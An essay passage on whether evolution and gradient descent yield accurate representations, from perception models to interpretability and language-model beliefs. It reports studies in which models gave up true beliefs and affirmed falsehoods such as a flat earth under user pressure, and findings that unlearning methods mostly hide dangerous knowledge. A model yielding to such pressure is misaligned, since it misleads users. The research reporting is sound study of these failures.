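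Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), argues that Hoffman's case works only on an extremely impoverished picture of how agents and the world are connected. His counterexamples involve information that is useful only when an agent combines several signals. Suppose that soft red berries and hard green ones are edible, that hard red berries and soft green ones are poisonous, and that all four kinds are equally common. A berry of either colour then has a 50% chance of being edible, so eyes that registered only how good a berry is likely to be would not distinguish red from green. An animal whose eyes register colour can combine it with touch and choose correctly every time.

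In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci and colleagues add environmental change to Hoffman's model. The modified model predicts that organisms with at least partly accurate vision will be more successful.

Berke and colleagues ran the fullest simulations on this side, starting from two observations about human perception. First, people use the same perceptions for many purposes. Someone looking at a branch may want a weapon, a walking stick or firewood. Second, what people see doesn't seem to change with their purpose, just as two equal lines in an illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Psychologists call this cognitive impenetrability. Together, these would mean that one encoding has to serve many purposes. If the frog also eats fly larvae that live mostly in fresh water, an encoding that makes the freshest and saltiest pools look alike will help it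 choose where to lay eggs but make it harder to find food.

Each simulation began with 1,000 agents. Each agent had a random encoding that made each of 11 amounts of a resource look either red or green. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an agent was offered between 2 and 11 amounts and had to choose one. It used that round's payoff function to calculate which colour was worth more on average, then took an amount of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring. The offspring inherited the encoding, except that the colour assigned to each amount had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing.

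Berke and colleagues counted an encoding as veridical if a single boundary separated all the amounts encoded as red from all those encoded as green. Only about 1% of possible encodings meet this definition. They excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall with the amount, since those would favour a single boundary anyway.

With one payoff function, a veridical encoding was the most common one after 1,500 generations in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman would predict. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. An animal doesn't need thousands of goals for this to happen. It took that many here because the payoff functions were random, so many of them were nearly the same. In a second set of simulations with just two payoff functions, a veridical encoding was the most common about 10% of the time when the functions overlapped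 almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by only a tenth.

The standard for "veridical" perception is low here. An agent that sees only whether there are more than five units of something perceives very little of the world, even if it is never wrong about that. The agents also know exactly what each amount is worth for the current goal, which real animals have to learn or inherit. But these features don't favour either kind of agent, since interface agents in the simulation see two colours and have the same knowledge.

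The result depends more on the assumption that perception can't change with the goal, known as cognitive impenetrability. If a pool looked different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs, each goal could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues accept that this assumption is controversial and present their conclusion as conditional on it. They also allow that interfaces may evolve in animals with more dimensions of perception than tasks, or in animals with very few goals, such as a dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung.

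### Which distinctions selection preserves

In a 2012 paper, Hoffman and Manish Singh asked whether more goals would lead to more accurate perception. They saw no principled reason why this would happen, but left the question open until someone developed detailed mathematical models. Dalla Riva provided such a model in March 2026.

In it, an animal uses its percept to estimate how much the present state is worth for the task at hand. If its encoding puts several states into one group, its best estimate for any of them is the group's average value. The risk of an encoding is the square of the resulting error, averaged over all states and tasks. Dalla Riva proves that this risk is a sum over the pairs of states that the encoding merges. For each merged pair a and b, the amount added is:

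[P(a) × P(b) / P(group)] × D(a, b)

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two states, and P(group) is the probability of the group that contains them. D(a, b) is the squared difference between the values of a and b, averaged over all the tasks, so common tasks count for more than rare ones. Pairs of states that the encoding puts in different groups add nothing.

Suppose the frog lives among three equally common kinds of pool: fresh, brackish and very salty. For laying eggs, they are worth 0, 10 and 0 respectively, and for feeding, 10, 5 and 0. If the frog only lays eggs, D is zero for fresh and very salty pools, so merging them adds no risk. If it lays eggs and feeds equally often, D is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. The bracket is (1/3 × 1/3)/(2/3), or 1/6, so merging them adds a risk of about 8.3.

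An encoding has zero risk if and only if it merges only states that have the same value as each other for every task. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical. It preserves every distinction that any task requires and may discard the others. Adding tasks can make more distinctions necessary, while those already required remain so.

The animal also needs enough percepts. With three, the frog can distinguish all three kinds of pool, but with two it has to treat two kinds alike. Grouping brackish pools with either of the other kinds gives a D of 62.5 and a risk of about 10.4. With two percepts, the frog still does best by treating fresh and very salty pools alike, although the difference now matters to it. Hoffman's conclusion can therefore hold for creatures with several goals if they can distinguish very little.

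The theorem also shows that, with one task, a veridical encoding has no more risk than an interface that merges states of equal value, provided that the animal has enough percepts for either. Selection then doesn't remove the veridical encoding, but it doesn't protect it from mutation either, so interface encodings can spread simply because there are more of them.

Knowing which encoding is best doesn't tell us whether evolution will find it. Dalla Riva proves that in a very large population, selection and mutation lead to the best encodings that mutation can reach from where the population starts, and that these may be worse than the best possible ones. (The result about which encodings have no risk doesn't depend on natural selection, and other researchers have proved similar theorems about trained agents.)

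His simulations show how much the size of the differences matters. Populations of 500 agents, with 11 states and 11 percepts, evolved for 5,000 generations under six kinds of task. For one kind, the smallest D for any two states was about 1.0, and roughly 63% of agents evolved to distinguish all 11 states, compared with about 1 in 7,000 random encodings. For another, the smallest D was about 0.22, and the share of agents was 17%. For the other four, the share was close to zero because mutation destroyed the finest distinctions faster than selection could restore them.

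The agents in those last four groups still performed well, and their average risk was lower than that of the group that distinguished the most states. They merged states that differed very little in value, so their mistakes hardly mattered. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a creature distinguishes everything its tasks require.

A defender of the interface theory could accept all of Dalla Riva's results, because a desktop with a different icon for every file is still an interface. Hoffman's definition of veridical perception requires relations among percepts to reflect relations in the world, such as the order from fresh to salty, whereas an ecologically veridical frog could use any three percepts for its pools as long as they were different. Berke and colleagues' simulations are better evidence on whether selection favours percepts that preserve such relations. Their agents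 had far fewer colours than amounts, and with enough different goals the best way to use two colours was to divide the amounts in their natural order. This result depends on similar amounts usually having similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues think any useful sense must meet this condition, because perceiving a dimension with no regular connection to fitness would be pointless.

### A world with four states

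In *When Does Less Information Pay?* (November 2026), Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues examined a world small enough for them to check every possible encoding. It has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can imagine that the left digit is 1 if there is a snake in a tree, and the right digit is 1 if there is fruit. Each encoding sorts the four states into groups, which can be done in 15 ways. For each encoding, they calculated how many bits of information about the world it keeps and the best score an agent could get with it on each task.

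| States the agent can tell apart | Bits kept | Left-digit score | Right-digit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01} from {10, 11} | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| {00, 10} from {01, 11} | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| {00, 10} from {01} from {11} | 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| {00, 01} from {10} from {11} | 1.5 | 100% | 75% |
| All four | 2 | 100% | 100% |

An animal that cares only about snakes needs just one bit, which records whether a snake is present. The encoding in the third row keeps more information but does worse on snakes, because it doesn't distinguish an empty tree from one with a snake and no fruit. For a single task, an encoding with less information can therefore do better if it keeps what that task requires. But only the encoding that keeps all four states apart gets a perfect score on both snakes and fruit.

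An encoding that keeps all the distinctions of another and adds new ones can't have a lower best score, because the animal can ignore the additions. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues made 135 such comparisons. The finer encoding did better in 90 and equally well in the other 45.

That holds before subtracting any penalty for information. If the animal faces both tasks equally often, seeing only snakes gives it an average score of 75%, while seeing everything gives it 100% but takes one extra bit. The extra bit is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is less than a quarter of a perfect score. Similarly, in the 2010 simulations, exact perception won when the penalty for information was small and lost when it was large.

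### From perception to belief

Together, the models give good reason to expect accurate perception of differences that matter for several purposes, in creatures that have enough percepts and information that is easy enough to get. People have many purposes, so this covers much of what they see. But selection did not favour preserving distinctions that no task depended on. Bees, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us. Our eyes miss these patterns rather than misrepresent them, and nobody could have discovered them by looking harder.

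The models also concern perceptions, which aren't beliefs. In a rejoinder in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), Hoffman described perceptual experiences as "satisficing solutions", or good-enough solutions, to the problem of getting more fitness points than one's competitors. A reader objected that the contents of perception aren't propositions, so they can't be true or false. On that view, an encoding can be more or less accurate, but only a judgment, such as that a pool is too salty, can be true or false.

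Plantinga could accept every result of these models, because an encoding is much the same as what he calls an indicator. A naturalist still needs a link between behaviour and content, like the one Law proposes, to get from accurate encodings to true beliefs.

Even with the link, beliefs often go beyond what anyone perceives. For thousands of years, people saw accurately where the sun was in the sky and used it to tell the time and find their way, but most of them believed that it went round the earth.

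## What evolution and gradient descent cannot rebuild, 1977 to 2026

Evolution can reach only some designs from a population's starting point. Dalla Riva's model showed this for perception, and the limit also applies to whole brains. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, so no lineage could stop functioning while a new design evolved.

### Evolution as tinkering

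In the best-known account of this limit, the lecture *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) rejected the common comparison between natural selection and an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one gets close to the best that current technology allows. Jacob thought selection was more like a tinkerer, who has no particular product in mind and makes something useful out of whatever is at hand, such as a radio cabinet from a broken chair.

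In his account, lungs began in freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen. The fish swallowed air and absorbed some oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured fish whose gullets had pouches, and the pouches gradually became lungs. Each stage helped the fish that had it. As a result, air and food still share a passage in the human throat, which is why people can choke.

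Tinkerers who start with different materials end up with different products. The octopus eye evolved separately from ours but works almost exactly like it. Its light-sensitive cells point towards the light, while ours point away from it. Our nerve fibres therefore run in front of those cells and leave the eye through a gap among them. This gives each human eye a small, permanent blind spot, which the octopus doesn't have. Human vision is still very good, and people rarely notice the error because the brain fills in the blind spot to match its surroundings.

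### A better design out of reach

Reversing the human retina would take many changes, and an eye with only some of them would probably see worse than the present one. A toy case with two changes shows how this can stop selection from producing the full set. An animal with neither change has a fitness of 1.00. Either change alone lowers its fitness to 0.95, but both together raise it to 1.10.

Suppose that each change arises once in a million births, and that offspring copy a single parent. Selection removes 5% of the carriers of a single change in every generation, so only about one animal in 50,000 has the first change at any time, and as many have the second. For an animal to have both, the missing change must arise in a child of one of these rare carriers:

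2 × (1/50,000) × (1/1,000,000) = 4 in 100 billion births

In a population of 10,000, that happens about once in 2.5 million generations. The new line then has only about an 18% chance of surviving its first few generations, when it can easily die out by chance, so the average wait is about 14 million generations. In a population of 10 billion bacteria, the wait is about 14 generations once the single carriers have built up.

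Sexual reproduction can make it even harder for the better design to spread. Suppose the two changes are on different chromosomes and the first animal to have both mates with an ordinary one. If an average animal has two children, this one has 2.2 on average, but only a quarter of them, or 0.55, inherit both changes. That is too few to replace the parent, so the combination tends to disappear even though it is the fittest.

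Jacob describes how inheriting an extra copy of a gene can remove the obstacle. The original keeps working, so mutations can build up in the spare copy without much harm, and occasionally they give it a new use. In the toy case, a spare copy might let animals carry one change without loss until the other occurs.

The toy case illustrates Stich's second reason for denying that evolution guarantees reliable thinking. Even if the fittest possible mind were reliable, selection might never produce it. Sometimes selection can't preserve the best combination once it exists. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with two copies or none. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and develop sickle-cell disease, and another quarter inherit none.

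Stich is right that there is no guarantee. But a design can fall short of the best and still work well enough, as a lung made from a gullet still supplies enough oxygen. We can't tell from his second reason how far the human mind falls short of the best design, or whether the shortfall affects the truth of our beliefs more than, say, our speed.

### The patchwork mind

Jacob's last example was the human brain. He relied on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who held that evolution added a new reasoning layer, the neocortex, to mammals' older emotional brain without fully coordinating the two. Jacob compared this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart. Neuroscientists have since largely abandoned MacLean's scheme, because the older parts of the brain changed along with the newer ones and other vertebrates have counterparts of the cortex. Jacob's general point doesn't depend on the scheme,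 but we can't use it to explain why people's emotions distort their beliefs.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a fuller case in *Kluge* (2008), named after engineers' slang for a clumsy solution that works. His main evidence comes from memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can retrieve it exactly. People retrieve memories using cues, so what they remember depends on where they are, what they have just been thinking about and how a question is worded. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates averaged about 41 miles an hour when the question used the word "smashed" to describe the collision, and 34 when it used "hit".

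Marcus argued that this kind of memory also distorts beliefs. A claim acts as a cue, so the examples that come to mind first are the ones that fit it. Nobody designing a mind to weigh evidence would choose a memory that favors one side in this way. Someone who suspects that a colleague is lazy will easily remember the afternoons when the colleague left early, and may sincerely conclude that the evidence supports the suspicion.

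There is a good case that human memory is better designed than this suggests. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how often words appeared in *New York Times* headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this likelihood declined in much the same way as people's memory does over time. If people forget things at about the rate they stop needing them, forgetting looks less like a fault. Marcus accepted that cues are useful but thought a memory could have both cues and addresses. He pointed out that Internet search engines use cues to find items stored at exact addresses.

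But a search engine can run on warehouses full of computers, while a brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. A mistake is evidence of patchwork only if a better design was possible with the same resources. We know a better arrangement of the retina was possible because the octopus has one. No known animal has an address-based memory, so it isn't clear whether human memory is a kluge or a sensible compromise. Either way, people have the same biases, and the biases matter more than their origin to whether people's beliefs are true.

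### The same obstacle in a network

Gradient descent also improves what is already there, and the toy case can be rewritten for a network with two weights, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Training tries to raise this score:

score = 1 − 0.05(x + y) + 0.20xy

The score is 1.00 when both weights are 0. It is 0.95 when only one of them is 1, and 1.10 when both are 1. If both start at 0, a small increase in either lowers the score, so training leaves them there. Adjusting both weights at once doesn't help, because the procedure computes the slope for each weight with the other held fixed.

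The slope for x is −0.05 + 0.20y, which is positive whenever y is above 0.25. Likewise, the slope for y is positive whenever x is above 0.25. With very small steps, training reaches the better design from any starting point where x and y add up to more than 0.5. If developers choose the starting weights at random, as they usually do, seven starting points in eight lead to the better design. A large network has billions of weights, so there is usually some direction in which its error still falls. Training is therefore less likely to get completely stuck than in this example, although it still moves by small steps from its current weights.

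Training also can't change a model's architecture, the basic layout within which it makes adjustments. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence. The model therefore takes at most about 500 sequential steps to produce each word or part of a word, and adjusting its weights can't add a layer.

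Evolution can change the basic layout of a brain through mutations that affect how genes build it, but it does so slowly and without foresight. Developers can give their next network an entirely new layout because they have a plan and don't need every intermediate version to work. This makes them engineers in Jacob's sense, although gradient descent itself does not plan ahead. AI development as a whole is therefore less limited by its past than evolution or gradient descent alone.

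### What each optimiser can adjust

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, compares evolution to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and can't tell which ones mattered, so the only way to learn is to let many businesses try different things and see which survive. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it gets feedback on every weight. In one comparison Gwern cites, gradient-based methods needed between a third and a tenth as much practice on Atari video games as an evolutionary method.

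The two processes also store very different amounts of information. The human genome's roughly 3 billion DNA letters would fill about 750 megabytes. Llama's 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much. *Deep Differences* argues that natural selection therefore depends much more on simple, general solutions, while gradient descent can store a very large number of specific patterns.

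Genes also affect beliefs less directly than weights do. They help build a brain that can learn that the kitchen tap is leaking, but they don't contain that belief. The AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasized this difference when he criticized the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew very quickly once culture began, after millions of years of slow evolution.

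Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes more than a billion in the 20 years of a human generation. In most species, all this learning is lost when the animal dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Culture allowed people to pass some of their learning on. Pope estimates that if one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Gradient descent changes the network that developers keep, so they don't delete the result of billions of steps of learning and then make one small change to the next learner's design.

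Gwern describes one exception, a project at the AI company DeepMind in which 30 game-playing agents learned by reinforcement learning while an evolutionary process replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. But Pope is right about how developers train most large models, and this affects how evolved and trained minds compare. Selection could favour people who learned well without affecting what any of them believed about a particular tap, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the states that carry a network's information about taps. It can correct far more details than selection could, but it can also teach the network a particular mistake, such as the saying about lightning, if the mistake lowers the loss.

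### How tangled is the result?

If training builds on whatever is already there, a network might contain a jumble of mechanisms that happen to give the right answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

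The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next 15. An evolutionary program made small changes to the networks that drew the pictures and sometimes added new neurons, the simple units that make up a network. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout and random weights and used gradient descent to train it to copy the finished skull, and the copy looks identical.

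Kumar and colleagues could see what every neuron did by displaying its activity as a picture. In the bred network, a left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons handled the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight might make the mouth taller or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides became symmetrical only at the last step, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, fractured because several mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because those mechanisms interfere with each other.

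This could affect how accurate a language model is on unfamiliar subjects. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three attempts. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. A model with a single mechanism for addition would give the same answer to both questions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes become harder to find in larger models, but they argue that the disorder could remain, since the trained skull network has it and still makes no mistakes.

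The experiment doesn't show that gradient descent is worse than evolution. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain, and they expect an evolutionary method with one fixed target to produce similar disorder. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target and might turn an egg into a teapot. Each change had to remain useful when the purpose changed, as with the many goals in Berke and colleagues' simulations. The users also rewarded recognisable shapes at every stage, whereas the trained network learned only from the finished skull. Language models learn from a vast range of text, so a network trained on one picture is weak evidence about them.

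Researchers who look inside language models had long suspected a different kind of tangle, in which a single neuron serves several unrelated functions. The most famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons has to store unrelated things in the same ones.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand another 2 to 4%. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks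 the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

According to Cammarata, neurons develop much as Jacob's lungs did. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Each extension grew out of the one before, though someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

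He also found a fault that training couldn't repair but people could, by changing the network's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, made sense. When Cammarata used newer architectural features, with the same training data and a network of the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program,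 though the two have nothing in common except the name.

Both findings have limits. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to predict a piece of text almost as well as usual. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Someone who understood each of those neurons might still not understand how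 they work together.

So Cammarata could be right about single neurons while Kumar and colleagues are right about whole networks. A model might have one set of neurons that only adds pencils and another that only adds chickens. Each neuron would have a single clear job, but the model's knowledge of addition would still be split between the two sets. A neuron with a clear job could also represent something false, in which case the main benefit of its clarity would be to help people find the mistake.

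Correcting the mistake may be harder. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that when developers train a finished model further, it reuses what its neurons learned in pretraining. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, as we would expect from a process that changes what already exists as little as it needs to.

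### Outgrowing the design

People have the same difficulty with their own habits of thought, but they have found ways round it. The philosopher David Papineau begins with the many experiments in which people reason badly. In one puzzle, 1% of people have a certain cancer. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the disease. Many people think that someone who tests positive probably has cancer. But out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and test positive, and 99 of the other 990 test positive too:

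10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9%

In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau asks how a species that gets this wrong could have sent people to the moon. He answers that people can notice that a way of thinking leads to mistakes, look for a better one and train themselves to use it. He thinks this takes only two abilities, both of which evolved for other reasons. One is understanding that beliefs can be false. By about the age of four, children know that if Sally leaves her sweets in a basket and her mother moves them, Sally will still look in the basket. The other is working out how to get what one wants. Someone with both abilities can want to avoid false beliefs like Sally's and think of ways to do so.

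The old habits don't disappear. The wrong answer to the cancer puzzle still feels right to many people who can do the calculation, just as an optical illusion persists after we measure it. Papineau suggests that we still follow the quick answer when we are in a hurry, and follow the calculated one when we have time and the matter is important. The new method operates alongside the old one, as Jacob would expect. This limits what Papineau's answer can explain, because people won't stop to calculate unless they suspect a mistake.

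Instruments let people make up for faults they can't remove. The naked eye can't make out the phases of Venus, but in 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it goes through a full set, like the moon. Venus could not do this if it always stayed between the earth and the sun, as the standard astronomy of the time required. His observations showed that Venus goes round the sun, though they didn't prove that the earth moves.

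Notation does the same for memory. Papineau points out that early astronomers kept records to avoid errors about the past, and that merchants adopted double-entry bookkeeping to avoid errors in their accounts. A person who can hold only a few numbers in mind can multiply very large ones on paper. Writing helps a language model similarly. Llama takes only about 500 steps in a row for each piece of a word, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, so its fixed layout no longer limits the length of its reasoning.

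A proof breaks an argument into steps that other people can check. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and its author gets each one right 99% of the time. The whole proof is correct only about 37% of the time. If two other people check every step, and each independently catches 90% of the errors, the chance that a step is still wrong falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The whole proof is now correct about 99% of the time, although nobody has become better at reasoning. But if both checkers learned a false theorem from the same textbook, neither will object when the author uses it.

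## Systems trained to predict: what they represent and why they err, 2021 to 2026

A language model learns from far more textbooks than any person could read, and it can learn false theorems from them as well as true ones. Some people think that a system trained to predict the next word has no beliefs, so it makes no sense to ask whether its beliefs are reliable.

### Do language models have beliefs?

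This denial often rests on a debunking argument. When a model answers "Madrid" to a question about the capital of Spain, for example, the sceptic says that its training fully explains the answer, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything about Madrid. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that the argument works only if accepting the explanation from training means rejecting the explanation from belief, and the explanation from training is the better one.

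Explaining behavior by its physical mechanism is often compatible with explaining it by beliefs. Neurons can explain how a woman's arm reaches for her toolbox, but most people still think she reaches for it because she believes the tap is leaking. If a model couldn't have beliefs because it only multiplies matrices, the same argument would seem to rule out beliefs in people, whose brains are only neurons firing. Next-word prediction also includes many different tasks. One way to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the inference, so training on prediction doesn't show that a system hasn't learned to reason.

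Explaining a model's output by its beliefs can also be more informative than explaining it by next-word prediction. Whatever a model writes, we can say afterwards that it was predicting the next word. If we say that it understands false beliefs, we expect it to pass new versions of the puzzle about Sally's sweets, and we can test whether it does. Grzankowski and his co-authors allow that the debunking argument is stronger against the claim that models are conscious, because training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why models produce similar descriptions. They conclude that we may provisionally credit models with beliefs and desires but should be more cautious about consciousness.

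Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to nine models helps predict what they do. In one task, a model gets a real patient's age, smoking status and other details, and answers 16 questions about chronic kidney disease. Three ask how likely the patient is to have it, and 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. The other two tasks are about identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task has 500 cases.

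Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 15% chance of having the disease. It should recommend screening if the instruction is to screen anyone above 10%, but not if the cutoff is 20%. It should accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise:

0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50

If the bet wins only 4 points, the result is −0.25, so the model should refuse. Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about each patient by a single number, estimated it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the other answers.

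This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for kinds of question, and even whole tasks, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their formula. Using two numbers for each belief instead of one made no detectable difference. Weaker models were much less predictable and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision took the form of a bet.

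A belief of this kind can be partly specific to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

The study is good evidence that capable models have states that do much of what beliefs do, at least in simple decisions. But it tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. A model that greatly overestimated every patient's risk could do just as well, as could Plantinga's tribe, whose members act quite consistently on their false beliefs about witches.

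### Beliefs under pressure

People have some beliefs they would hardly ever give up, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for similarly firm beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They began each conversation with a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat or that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the models rejected. They then applied 20 kinds of pressure, one after another. These included social appeals, such as asking the model to trust the user as a friend, and philosophical arguments, such as that a model has only its training data and so can't know that people landed on the moon.

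Every model accepted the falsehood or suspended judgment in at least one conversation. DeepSeek Reasoner said that the earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. Some of the newer models resisted the social pressure but yielded to the philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in text, then applied this to the fact in question, and finally stopped affirming the fact.

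The philosophical arguments are debunking arguments about the model's origin. Vavova's distinction between evidence of error and lack of proof of reliability suggests a better answer. A model could admit that it can't prove its training data reliable and still maintain that the earth is round, as most people do when they can't answer a sceptic.

The finding that every model gave way is weaker than it sounds. Sokol and her co-authors counted a model as failing if it gave way in just one of five runs, and they counted suspending judgment as giving way. They didn't test people in the same conversations for comparison. A model might also say "the earth is flat" to please the user while its internal state stays the same.

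In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for this kind of gap between words and internal states. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They then had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and tested them on claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

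On their scale, 0 is the model's average internal score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 300 answers in character made it adopt the identity almost perfectly, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Sturgeon and his colleagues also had the model assert one of these false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. The model stood by its claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the period. It often backed down while staying in character.

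A more intensive method of character training raised the internal score by 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. Training on harmful medical advice, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, raised the score of some falsehoods by 0.28. Scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible.

So a model's output while playing a role is poor evidence of what it represents as true, though some kinds of training change both the output and the representation. The internal scores also need some caution, because the probe may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds or how likely it is to appear in text, and because a statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it.

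### What prediction rewards

A model's ability to keep Darwin's opinions separate from the facts is unsurprising. In pretraining it has to continue both Victorian letters and modern physics textbooks, and it predicts better if it distinguishes what each kind of writer would say. But it also has to predict the falsehoods that people write, such as the saying about lightning.

Suppose that 70% of the writers who complete a certain sentence repeat a common error and 30% write the truth. If a model gives the error a probability p and the truth 1 − p, its average loss is:

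loss = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

Its slope is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0.7. Any other value gives a higher loss:

| Probability given to the error | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.23 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

If people write an error 70% of the time, the model with the lowest possible loss gives that error a probability of 70%. It repeats the error 70% of the time if it picks its words at random according to their probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most likely word. A model that nearly always predicted the truth would have more than five times the lowest possible loss.

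Prediction can still reward a model for representing the truth. Suppose a quarter of the writers are careful and make the error 10% of the time, while the rest make it 90% of the time, which again gives 70% overall. A model that recognises careful writers can assign the error a probability of 10% for them and 90% for everyone else, which lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.33. If careful writers usually write what is true, representing the truth helps to predict them. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for acquiring true information, but not for favouring it when continuing a careless writer's text.

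In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested whether language models copy human errors. Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. Lin and her colleagues had chosen many of the questions because they fooled a version of GPT-3, so the results exaggerate how often models were wrong in general.

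According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), later training has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. TruthfulQA has also become less informative. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could answer a multiple-choice version correctly nearly 80% of the time without seeing the question.

### Errors without bad data

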